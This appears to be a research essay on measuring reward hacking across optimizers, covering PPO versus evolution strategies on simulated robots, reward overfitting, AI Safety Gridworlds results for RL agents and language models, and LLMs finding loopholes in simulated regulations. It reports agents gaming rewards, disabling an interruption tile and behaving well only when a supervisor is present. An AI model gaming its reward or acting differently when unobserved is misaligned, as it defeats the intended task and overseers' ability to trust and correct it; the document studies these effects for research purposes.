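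A reward tuned for one RL algorithm can work poorly for another. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with PPO and with FastTD3, a faster version of TD3. With a reward tuned for PPO, PPO learned a natural walk, while FastTD3 made abrupt arm movements that ruled out using the gait on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait but made PPO learn slowly and walk too slowly to be useful. Seo and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the original reward had been tuned for PPO, but they show the gaits only in images and videos and don't measure them.

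Researchers can check for a loophole without running an optimizer by writing the exploit by hand and scoring it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the target reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. Because these controllers involved no learning, the flaw must be in the reward. A scripted motionless Walker2D would provide the same kind of evidence for PyBullet, but it could not show how often a given optimizer would find the exploit.

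### Reward functions overfitted to a learner

The robot experiments compare a handful of reward functions, while Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) tested thousands in a much simpler world. They call a reward function overfitted if it beats an alternative with the algorithm and settings its designer used, but loses to that alternative across a wider range of both.

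The test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first trained agents with Q-learning, a basic RL algorithm, under 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the functions by the true score that the agents achieved, then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

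They then compared Q-learning with PPO and two other deep RL algorithms, A2C and DDQN, on 107 reward functions that human experts had written. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, agreed most, with a τ of 0.25. The other five pairs had τ values between −0.08 and 0.13. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each score was an average over only ten agents. Repeating the ranking with the same algorithm and new seeds would show how much.

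Picking the most extreme case can exaggerate a real difference between algorithms, as happened with one reward function. In the first ten runs, its cumulative true score over 5,000 training episodes was 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose it for 30 more runs because the gap was so large. After those runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still highly significant but had nearly halved.

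The experts' reward functions came from an experiment in which 30 people with RL experience each had an hour to train the best agent they could. Of the 22 whose data allowed a test, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, which is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, so the 68% may include some mild cases.

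Many of the experts also wrote rewards with loopholes. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under 53% of the final reward functions was not the intended one. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step in which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Much as with the upright bonus, the designer rewarded a useful intermediate state, and the agent could earn more by staying in it.

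The low correlations mean that a single reward function is a small sample for comparing exploits across algorithms. If ES games one reward and PPO does not, that is a finding about that reward, and a different reward might reverse it. However, Booth and colleagues studied only one simple world, and they measured the true score, not how often each algorithm used a particular exploit.

### Holding still with noisy actions

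The two algorithms also differ in how steadily they can control a robot. In the robot experiments, PPO's action noise started with a standard deviation of about 1 and could shrink during training. ES, which has its noise in the weights, controlled each robot almost deterministically, and Pagliuca and colleagues added noise of only 0.01 to its actions.

A posture that a robot can hold indefinitely when it acts deterministically may collapse when every joint gets a random push at every step. Pagliuca and colleagues think this could explain why robots trained with PPO don't just stand still, since they can't do so reliably. It could also explain why PPO needs the bonus, since the robots must learn not to fall before they can learn to walk.

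Milano and Nolfi found a similar difference in two Atari games, Centipede and Breakout, with five runs each. ES moved the player to one position and kept it there for most of the game, while PPO kept moving it around. Staying put worked very well in Centipede, where ES outscored PPO. In Breakout it was a poor strategy that ES could not escape, and PPO scored higher. These results show that the two methods tend towards different kinds of solution, though neither behaviour is clearly gaming, since a high score was the aim.

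Milano and Nolfi describe these simple strategies as inaccessible to PPO. That is probably too strong, because PPO can learn to make its actions nearly certain. If a player has a 5% chance of a stray move at each step, it stays in place for 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, but with a 0.1% chance it does so 90% of the time. Holding still is therefore hard for PPO to discover early in training, when its actions are most random. The Atari settings also gave PPO a small reward for randomness, which discouraged near-certain actions.

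TD3 and SAC don't fit the noise explanation well. TD3's policy is deterministic, so it should be able to walk without the bonus, as ES does, but it failed on Walker2D. SAC, like PPO, has a stochastic policy and so should need the bonus, but it usually walked without it. Milano and Nolfi accept that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore.

Milano and Nolfi tested the effect of noise by giving ES the same kind of action noise as PPO. On Hopper, Walker2D and the humanoid, ES then performed significantly worse than with deterministic actions. Noise of 0.01, however, did no harm and improved performance on Hopper and the humanoid. But they report only performance, and a lower score could mean that the robots could no longer stand still or that they could no longer learn anything. To test whether noise prevents the exploit, someone would have to train robots using ES with action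 noise and the upright bonus, then count how many stood still.

Action noise can also help an algorithm find an exploit, as GRPO's random sampling may have done in the conciseness experiment. Noise should help with exploits that need one unusual action and hinder those that need a long stretch of steady control.

PPO can also settle for an easy source of reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which PPO agents earned reward for keeping their simulated needs satisfied. The agents learned to use an easy action that reset those needs, and they stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned more. ES exploited the upright bonus in much the same way, though by balancing rather than pressing a button.

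### Whether to equalize the noise

Researchers could treat exploration noise as part of each optimizer or try to make it the same for both.

An engineer choosing between PPO and ES should compare them with their usual noise, because that is how the engineer will run them. The engineer wants to know which algorithm will produce a robot that stands still. Avoiding this exploit counts in PPO's favour even if PPO does so only because its actions are noisy.

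To explain why the algorithms differ, a researcher has to separate the effect of the noise from that of the rule that updates the weights. If ES stopped exploiting the bonus when it had PPO's noise, it would be wrong to say that evolution is more prone to gaming than RL. But the same noise may not suit both methods. ES performed badly with PPO's noise, and PPO, like GRPO, cannot learn without any.

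Some tests avoid this difficulty. A researcher could take a robot that ES has trained to stand still, add PPO's noise to its actions and see how long it stays up. If it falls immediately, the noise would be enough to make the exploit worthless to PPO early in training. The researcher could also start a PPO run from the ES-trained robot to see whether PPO keeps the exploit or abandons it.

Results can also depend on whether action noise is on when researchers evaluate the final policy. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), which describes entries to a competition on controlling a simulated walker, reports that one team's RL policy always scored worse in training than in tests without action noise. Turning off the noise could therefore make a policy look more or less prone to an exploit than it was during training.

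### Networks and default settings

Several other differences between ES and PPO, including network size, could have contributed to the results. On Hopper and Walker2D, Milano and Nolfi gave ES a network with 64 hidden units, while PPO's had two layers of 256. On Hopper, that is roughly 1,200 weights for ES and 70,000 for PPO. They did not test whether ES would also stand still with the larger network, or whether PPO could learn without the bonus with the smaller one.

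Where possible, Milano and Nolfi took the settings for ES from Salimans and colleagues and those for PPO from a public collection of tuned settings. Both sets were presumably chosen because they worked with the usual rewards, so removing the bonus may have put PPO at a disadvantage that some retuning would have reduced. This would be a version of the unequal tuning discussed in the last section. But PPO also failed when Pagliuca and colleagues used another library's defaults, so one unlucky choice of settings probably isn't the whole explanation.

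### One reward for both, or one each

Milano and Nolfi conclude that comparing algorithms without optimizing the reward for each "can be useless". Their results support this for comparisons of performance. ES looks incapable of teaching Hopper to walk with the standard reward, and PPO looks incapable of it with a reward for speed alone. Neither result shows much about what the algorithm can do when a competent engineer sets it up.

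The advice to adapt the reward to each algorithm can defeat the purpose of comparing exploits, because the algorithms need the same specification to face the same loopholes. If ES trains without the upright bonus and PPO trains with it, ES cannot exploit the bonus, and we cannot tell from its good behaviour whether it would. Adapting the reward also means closing the loopholes that each algorithm finds, which removes the exploits the researchers want to count.

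Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, a fixed one that states the task and another that engineers can adjust to help their algorithm learn. This works well for measuring performance, because every algorithm's final score comes from the same fixed reward. It only partly helps with exploits, because the algorithms still train on different rewards, and an exploit of one training reward may not exist in another.

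Potential-based shaping offers a possible way around this. The designer chooses a function Φ that measures how promising a state is, for example how upright the robot is, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the robot moves from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the terms cancel over an episode and leave only the difference between the last state and the first. A robot would gain by getting up and lose by falling over, but it would earn nothing for standing still for 1,000 steps. In theory, adding such a term does not change which policy is best, so each algorithm could have its own Φ while the underlying specification stayed the same.

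*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a running humanoid and found it much less sensitive to the scale of the terms. But the theory covers only the best policy, and ES on PyBullet may have stopped at a local optimum, so shaping could still change which exploits an algorithm finds during training. It is also unclear whether a potential-based term would help PPO enough to learn to walk on Hopper and Walker2D.

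Both robot studies used a crossed design, which needs no such theory. They trained every algorithm under every version of the reward, so within each version all the algorithms had the same specification. Results from the standard reward alone suggest that ES is prone to standing still. The full results show that, on these two robots, ES stands still when the reward includes a large upright bonus, and PPO does not walk without one.

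## Changing what the agent can see and do

Two optimizers can train on the same reward and still have different exploits available, because the experimenter also decides what each agent observes and which actions it can take. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early systematic evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that these choices change how much an agent games its reward.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

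Pan and colleagues trained RL agents in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, the agent tightens, loosens or maintains social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Another agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the last flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

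They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks and paired each with a "true" reward, which they measured but did not train on. Then they varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator, and checked whether the true reward fell as the network grew.

| Simulator (algorithm) | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PPO) | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
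| Traffic (PPO) | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic (PPO) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic (PPO) | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID (PPO) | Underweights health | No | No |
| COVID (PPO) | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (IMPALA) | Underweights smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (IMPALA) | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
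| Glucose (SAC) | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt cases "phase transitions", because the agent's behaviour changes in kind at some network size. When the proxy was average speed, the self-driving car learned with small networks to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. With larger networks, it learned to stop on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

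Most effect sizes appear only in plots, but Pan and colleagues' benchmark of the traffic and COVID policies gives some idea of them. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others. Excluding ambiguous cases, 38 of 74 policies were problematic, and the share ranged from 30% to 75% across five tasks. These shares are not run-level exploit rates, because the policies came from networks of deliberately different sizes.

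### Finer actions and better observations

In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a number ε. With ε = 1, for example, any acceleration weaker than 0.5 becomes zero, so the agent cannot adjust its speed gently. As they made ε smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

They changed the observations in the COVID simulator by testing more of the population, which gave the agent a better estimate of how many people were infected. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, while the true reward fell slightly.

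Pan and colleagues count finer actions and better observations, along with larger networks and longer training, as increases in "optimization power". That label fits awkwardly here, because a more powerful optimizer should earn more proxy reward and these agents didn't. It seems more natural to say that the finer interface let the agent earn the same proxy reward in other ways, some of which were worse for the true objective. If so, comparing two optimizers at equal proxy reward would not reveal that one had a finer interface, even though that comparison helped with PPO and best-of-*n*.

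If one RL set-up games its specification more when its actions are finer, two optimizers with different interfaces may game to different extents for that reason alone. This mismatch can easily happen by accident. Rainbow, an RL algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, handles only discrete actions, whereas an evolution strategy can output any torque. An experimenter comparing the two on a robot has to discretize Rainbow's actions, and might not think to do the same for the evolution strategy.

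Pan and colleagues' experiments alone cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the environment, because they used only one algorithm in each simulator. For instance, the decline was gradual for glucose, where they used SAC, and abrupt for traffic, where they used PPO.

Agents may also have found an exploit where the table has a "no". When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell, although they had seen no such problem when they varied network size. The proxy that penalized shooting also rewarded survival, and some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which lets it survive without shooting.

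Later work has not confirmed that larger models generally game more. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues saw a clear increase in gaming with model size. But both studied language models, so the pattern may still hold for small networks trained from scratch.

### Five gridworlds, A2C and Rainbow

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of tiny environments that researchers have since used with a very different kind of agent. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each step costs one point, reaching a goal cell usually earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Every environment also has a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers actually wanted. In five environments it differs from the reward:

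- **Off-switch.** A tile on the direct route freezes the agent for the rest of the episode half the time. A button off the route disables the tile, and the agent should leave it alone.
- **Side effects.** A box blocks the way. The agent should push it somewhere from which it could push it back.
- **Absent supervisor.** A tile on a shortcut costs 30 points, but only in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present. The agent should always avoid it.
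- **Boat race.** The agent earns three points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. It should complete laps.
- **Tomato watering.** The agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered. Standing on a bucket tile makes them all look watered.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow on these tasks for a million steps, giving each algorithm the grid as a matrix of numbers. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs. If "worst" means lowest reward, they may have dropped some runs in which the agent didn't game the reward, since an agent that really waters tomatoes earns less than one that stands on the bucket. Readers therefore can't use the published averages to work out what fraction of runs gamed the reward.

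Both algorithms gamed four of the five environments. In the fifth, the off-switch environment, A2C pressed the button and Rainbow didn't, which looks like a clear "only A" result. The reward strongly favours pressing it. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent gets past the tile and −100 if it is frozen there, an average of −29. The route via the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38.

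A2C is on-policy, so it learns from the returns of its current behaviour, and frozen episodes count against the direct route. Rainbow is off-policy and can learn the value of actions other than the ones it currently prefers. When the tile freezes the agent, the environment replaces its chosen move, left, with a move up that leaves it in place. If Rainbow's memory records "up", Rainbow learns that going up gets nowhere and going left leads to the goal. It values the tile by the best available action, so being frozen doesn't lower its estimate of the direct route.

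If the memory recorded "left" instead, Rainbow would learn that going left often fails, and the button would become attractive. Leike and colleagues say that recording the actual move was important to the result and required a small change to their code. Whether Rainbow learns the exploit may therefore depend on which action the experimenter records in its memory.

### The same gridworlds for language models

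*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the gridworlds into text. At each step, a language model receives the grid as rows of characters, with "A" for itself and no key to the other symbols. It also receives its recent observations and moves, then writes out its reasoning and chooses one of the four directions. The prompt mentions neither a goal nor a reward.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four large models on all five specification problems without training them on any. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two of the five, absent supervisor and boat race.

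| Environment | A2C and Rainbow, trained | Four large language models, no training on the task | Qwen2.5, trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A2C presses the button, Rainbow doesn't | Qwen3-Thinking walks to the tile; both GPT models score badly | Not run |
| Side effects | Both ignore whether the box can go back | Average penalties of 6.4 to 9.5 points, out of 10 | Not run |
| Absent supervisor | Both take the shortcut when unsupervised | All take the shortcut, supervised or not | Takes the shortcut |
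| Boat race | Both go back and forth | Qwen3-Thinking completes laps; GPT-5-mini goes back and forth | Goes back and forth at every size |
| Tomato watering | Both use the bucket | Three of the four use it | Not run |

The two studies share the maps and the four moves, but almost everything else changed. The 2017 agents began as untrained networks, while the 2026 agents had already learned from huge amounts of text. The 2026 agents saw characters instead of numbers. They also saw the last four steps in the main tests and the last two during training. Lengthening that history to ten steps did not change the outcome in the absent supervisor environment, so history is probably not the main cause of the differences there.

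Çağatan and Zhao also cut episodes from 100 steps to 50 to save computation, which changes how much an agent gains from an exploit. An agent frozen in the off-switch environment loses 50 points instead of 100, so the average benefit of pressing the button falls from 67 points to 42.

The shorter episodes also make the boat race scores look worse than they are. The track has eight cells, with an arrow in the middle of each side, so a lap earns 12 points for the arrows and loses 8 for the steps. The net gain is half a point per step, or about 25 points in 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum as about 50, which they took from the 2017 study. Qwen3-Thinking's average of 24.1 therefore looks like half the possible score, even though it is close to the actual maximum of about 25.

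"Gaming" often misdescribes the behavior of models without task training, because they were neither shown the reward nor optimized for it. GPT-5-mini went back and forth in the boat race, but it averaged 9.4 points of reward, compared with 24.1 for the model that completed laps. It did worse on both the proxy and the intended objective, so this was ordinary failure rather than gaming.

The GRPO runs do show gaming. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 points of reward while their hidden performance ended near zero. A2C, Rainbow and GRPO all learned the same exploit through different interfaces, which is fairly good evidence that the environment causes the gaming.

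Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, because the models settle into moving back and forth before they sample a full lap. But moving back and forth earns three points for every two steps, minus two points for the steps themselves, which is exactly what laps earn, so the reward would not favor laps even if a model discovered them. That may be why adding a bonus for randomness did not help.

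### A model that ignores the supervisor

The absent supervisor results need similar care. The long way round takes nine steps and earns 41 points. Judging by the models' scores, the shortcut probably takes about five steps, which would earn 45 points without the 30-point punishment for the tile. The hidden performance function always subtracts those 30 points, but the reward subtracts them only when the supervisor is present. The first three rows below are calculated from these numbers, and the others are measured.

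| Agent | Reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 43 | 28 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 30 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two of three GRPO runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GRPO | about 40 | about 25 |

GPT-5-mini and the 7-billion-parameter model seem to ignore the supervisor, since they appear to accept the punishment in about half of their episodes. The 14-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to behave only when supervised, as A2C and Rainbow did. If that's right, the largest model was the best at gaming this environment, even though its hidden performance was also the highest. Its training stopped before it had fully converged, so its final policy might have been different.

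Çağatan and Zhao treat the gap between reward and hidden performance as a sign of reward hacking. Here the gap cannot distinguish an oblivious agent from one that exploits the supervisor's absence, because any agent that steps on the tile once in every unsupervised episode has a gap of 15 points, whatever it does when the supervisor is present. Counting how often the agent crosses the tile with and without the supervisor would distinguish the two.

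The gaps in the side effects environment, by contrast, can look smaller than they are, and Çağatan and Zhao do not regard them as large. The penalty for the box can never exceed 10 points, so an average penalty of 8 or 9 means the model usually left the box in a corner or against a wall.

### What letters tell a language model

A2C receives a lava tile as a number and has to learn from experience what that number means. Language models receive the letter "L", and Çağatan and Zhao found from the models' written reasoning that capable ones correctly took it for lava, although the prompt never explained the symbol. An arrow on the boat race track likewise shows a language model the intended direction, while A2C receives it as another number in a matrix. Text can therefore convey what the designer wanted even when the prompt doesn't state the goal.

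The letter that marks a tile can also mislead a model. In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-Thinking's reasoning showed that it had taken the interruption tile, "I", for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the item up. Its hidden performance score was 41.3, close to the 42 of an agent that walks straight to the goal, so the score could be misread as willingness to be switched off.

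The models may also have recognized the tasks. Leike and colleagues published the gridworlds and their code in 2017, with explanations of which behaviour is safe, so any recent model could have been trained on them. Çağatan and Zhao kept descriptions out of the prompt partly for this reason, but the models could still have recognized the maps. Qwen3-Thinking's laps might come from interpreting the arrows or from training on text about the boat race.

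Telling a model the goal had a large effect. In the boat race, Qwen3-Instruct's hidden performance rose from −9.1 without a stated goal to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao stress that this is still well below Qwen3-Thinking's 48.4, and conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and A2C could not be given the same help.

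Researchers could measure how much the symbols matter by swapping them for arbitrary letters and keeping the rules the same. Renumbering the tiles should make little difference to A2C, which starts training with no information about what they mean. If a language model stopped completing laps after the swap, its earlier success would have depended on the symbols. Mirroring the maps or redrawing the walls would partly test whether the model had recognized the published task.

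Other versions of the gridworlds add to the confusion. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also tests language models on the five specification problems or close variants.

The prompts in that study are much fuller. They include coordinates and how each action works, but never the safety objective. A software wrapper called *safe grid gym* offers a boat race in which the agent sees the last two boards instead of one. Two researchers could both report results on "the boat race" after giving their agents quite different information.

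### A boat that moves two cells at a time

A small change to the actions can remove the boat race exploit, even if the simulator, track and reward stay the same. For example, an experimenter could make each chosen move last for two steps, much as Atari experiments often repeat an action over several frames.

Each side of the track is three cells long, so a boat that starts in a corner can now stop only in corners. Every clockwise move crosses one arrow and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Every move back costs 2 points and earns nothing, because the boat crosses the arrow the wrong way. Going back and forth therefore loses a point per round trip, and over a 100-step episode the totals are:

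| Behaviour | One step per action | Two steps per action |
|---|---|---|
| Completing laps | 50 | 50 |
| Going back and forth | 50 | −25 |

With two-step actions, the boat can't gain net reward by collecting the same arrow repeatedly unless it goes round the track. To do so, it would have to turn around on an arrow tile, and it can't stop there.

Suppose optimizer A trains with one-step actions and games the reward in most of its runs, while B trains with two-step actions and never does. This difference would be no evidence that B resists the exploit, even though it would be highly significant statistically after a hundred runs each, because P(reachable) is zero for B. More seeds, equal compute and careful tuning would not fix this. The experimenter could find the problem in a few minutes by scripting the back-and-forth movement through both interfaces and comparing the scores.

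## Loopholes in simulated regulations: when two exploits count as the same

A boat that goes back and forth over one arrow is easy to recognise, whichever algorithm trained it, but exploits written in ordinary language are harder to match. Two plans for getting around a regulation can rely on the same gap in the rules even if they share hardly any wording, and plans that sound alike can rely on different gaps. Anyone who counts shared exploits therefore needs a rule for deciding which ones are the same, and the choice of rule can change the result completely.

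*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares RL with three other ways of searching for loopholes in SocioHack, its set of simulated regulations. It relies on a language model to decide which loopholes each method found.

### Seventy-two rule systems, sixty plans each

In each of SocioHack's 72 environments, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads a regulation, a role to play and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes a plan in prose. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, works out which of a fixed set of actions the plan involves, predicts their results and adds up the points. Qwen3-30B-A3B never sees the set of actions or the rules that determine the results.

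The 32 Historical environments come from real regulations that people exploited and authorities later amended. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. The 20 Synthetic environments contain planted loopholes. The 20 Fictional environments have the same loopholes and rule structure but are set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

Every method could generate 60 plans per environment. RL generated them in ten rounds of six and updated the model with a variant of GRPO after each round. When a plan succeeded, the system wrote a patch against it and added the patch to the next prompt. Iterated prompting also added patches to the prompt but never updated the model. EvoPrompt, the evolutionary search, merged and mutated earlier plans. Best-of-*n* generated all 60 plans in one pass, without patches.

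The main measure is recall, the percentage of known amendments for which at least one plan used the loophole that the amendment closes:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-*n* | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

The researchers conclude that updating the model's parameters lets RL find weaknesses that searches with a fixed model miss. The Historical results support this, but EvoPrompt matched RL on Synthetic, and best-of-*n* beat RL by 8.5 points on Fictional. They suggest that the gaps are smaller on these two subsets because each environment has one concentrated loophole, which every method finds early. That could explain a tie, but not why RL did worse on Fictional.

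The ranking also changed between Synthetic and Fictional, although only the story differs. Best-of-*n* gained 16 points from the change of story, while RL gained almost nothing. If recall depended only on the structure of the loopholes, the ranking should have been roughly the same on both subsets.

RL may have needed more training. A model trained with RL only on the Historical environments later beat direct RL training on both other subsets by more than 15 points. However, the researchers picked the best of several checkpoints for this comparison, and the model had trained on many more plans in total.

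### What sixty plans leave unequal

The budget of 60 plans leaves out the cost of RL's updates and the second model call that EvoPrompt needs for each new plan.

The methods also received different information. Best-of-*n* was given no information about which loopholes were already closed, so many of its 60 plans could exploit the same one. The closest comparison is between RL and iterated prompting, which both received patches. RL had higher recall on all three subsets, by 18 points on Historical, 5 on Synthetic and 1 on Fictional. These gaps are better evidence than RL's lead over best-of-*n* that updating the model helps.

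Even RL and iterated prompting faced different rules after the first round, because each method's regulations were patched against the exploits that method had found. Iterated prompting might have missed a loophole that RL found because an earlier patch had already closed it for iterated prompting.

The paper's appendices detail the training settings but don't give the number of random seeds, though they allow a rough estimate of how much the results vary by chance. On three Historical environments, the researchers repeated the RL training with five strengths of KL penalty, giving six runs per environment including the original. Average recall ranged from 67% to 73% with no clear trend, so the six runs are almost repeats. Within an environment, recall had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

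If every method varied this much on every Historical environment, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about two points. RL's 7.5-point lead over best-of-*n* would then be unlikely to come from luck in training. By the same reasoning, best-of-*n*'s lead on Fictional also looks real. But the standard error estimate is based on only three environments, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether other regulations would give the same result.

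The model seems to matter at least as much as the optimizer. With four other models, RL found 46% to 52% of the Historical amendments, fewer than best-of-*n* found with the main model. The researchers report only RL results for those four, so the evidence for RL's lead on Historical comes from one model.

### A language model decides what matches

To calculate recall, the researchers gave Gemini-3-flash one known amendment at a time, with a list of plans. The model classified each plan by whether it exploited the vulnerability that the amendment was written to fix.

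They checked this judge on 100 pairs of a plan and an amendment. The judge had called half of the pairs matches and half non-matches. Two people labelled every pair without seeing the judge's answer and agreed on 83. A third person settled the other 17. The judge agreed with the final label on 93 pairs. Its errors were three false matches and four missed matches.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

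$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With *p*ₒ = 0.93 and *p*ₑ = 0.50, kappa is 0.86, which is conventionally "almost perfect". If the two annotators each said "match" about half the time, their own kappa was only about 0.66. A judge can agree with the final labels better than the annotators agree with each other because each final label is, in effect, a majority vote of three people. Still, on about one pair in six, two careful readers disagreed about whether the loopholes were the same.

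The four missed matches are 8% of the 50 pairs that the judge called non-matches. If the judge compares an amendment with ten plans and rejects them all, and its errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of those plans really did match. Errors on plans from one run probably are not independent, so the true figure may be lower. Still, when the judge marks a loophole as unfound, that is only weak evidence that none of the plans found it.

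The researchers report one error rate for all the plans together. Comparing optimizers requires a separate rate for each one, because a judge that slightly favored the way RL's plans are written could falsely put RL ahead.

### One plan that matched nine amendments

The researchers acknowledge that the judge may give too much credit to broad strategies. In an environment about airline tickets, one RL plan matched nine of the ten known amendments, so it counted toward recall as much as nine separate discoveries would.

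In a longer run on the same environment, RL produced 65 loopholes that the researchers counted as unique, but together they matched only seven of the ten amendments. Either the two runs went very differently or the judge assessed the single plan leniently.

The breadth of individual plans also affects the averages. The Historical percentages are consistent with ten known amendments per environment. The first plan RL discovered in each environment covered 44% of them on average, or more than four amendments, while all its plans combined covered 61%. The first plans therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of RL's recall.

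Iterated prompting starts from the same model, but its first plans covered only 32%. If the first plans came from the first round, before any update, training cannot explain this 12-point gap. The gap might come from chance, different prompts or how each method's plans were selected. It could also come partly from the judge, because all three false matches in the validation sample were plans from the first training step that only did what the amendment requires.

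A stricter test of breadth would apply each amendment on its own and score the plan again. If a plan combines nine loopholes and an amendment closes one, the judge would count the amendment as a match for the plan, even though the other eight loopholes could still earn points.

### Behaviour characterization in novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary robotics needed a definition of "the same behaviour" for a different purpose. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, which rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots, regardless of how well it does the task. The algorithm therefore has to measure how different two behaviours are.

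A behaviour characterization is a function *b* that turns what a solution *x* does in an environment into a description *b*(*x*), usually a list of numbers. A distance *d*(*b*(*x*), *b*(*y*)) measures how far apart two behaviours are. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) gives these definitions and notes that researchers often leave them implicit. Novelty search uses the distance directly, but someone counting exploits must also choose a threshold below which two behaviours count as the same.

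Comparing behaviour is more useful here than comparing networks, because an evolution strategy and an RL algorithm might produce networks with very different weights that exploit the same bug. Comparing behaviour also avoids computing distances between structures, as Mouret and Doncieux (2012) point out in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*.

In one of Lehman and Stanley's experiments, a robot had to find its way through a maze full of dead ends. They described its behaviour only by where it stopped, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same. They then changed the description to see how much the choice mattered:

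| Description of the robot's behaviour | Result in the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| Up to 200 positions along the route | No significant loss of performance |
| One of 16 squares containing the final position | Solved, but about three times as slowly |
| Distance from the goal, which was also the usual score | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

Merging behaviours did relatively little harm when it grouped robots that stopped near each other. Merging them by score did much more harm because it grouped robots at opposite ends of the maze that were equally far from the goal. The score could take far more than 16 values, so the problem was which behaviours it merged. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging cannot be judged by its amount alone.

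The experiment measured how well a search worked, not how accurately someone can count exploits, but it is still a good reason not to treat two exploits as the same just because they earn similar scores.

Too much detail in a behaviour description can also cause problems. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites several studies in which novelty search did poorly because the description was vast or included features unrelated to the task. Lehman and Stanley's 200-position description did not have this problem, perhaps because every position in a maze is somewhat relevant to reaching the goal. An irrelevant feature can cause one exploit to be counted as many. For example, a robot that stands still with its left arm raised might be counted separately from one that stands still with its right arm raised, though both use the same loophole.

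### Four criteria and two Q\*bert exploits

Researchers could reasonably count two exploits as the same if they have the same score or outcome, follow a similar trajectory, use the same flaw, or if the same fix would close both. Novelty search offers tools for the first two criteria. SocioHack's judge combines the last two, since it looks for a shared flaw but identifies that flaw by the amendment that closed it.

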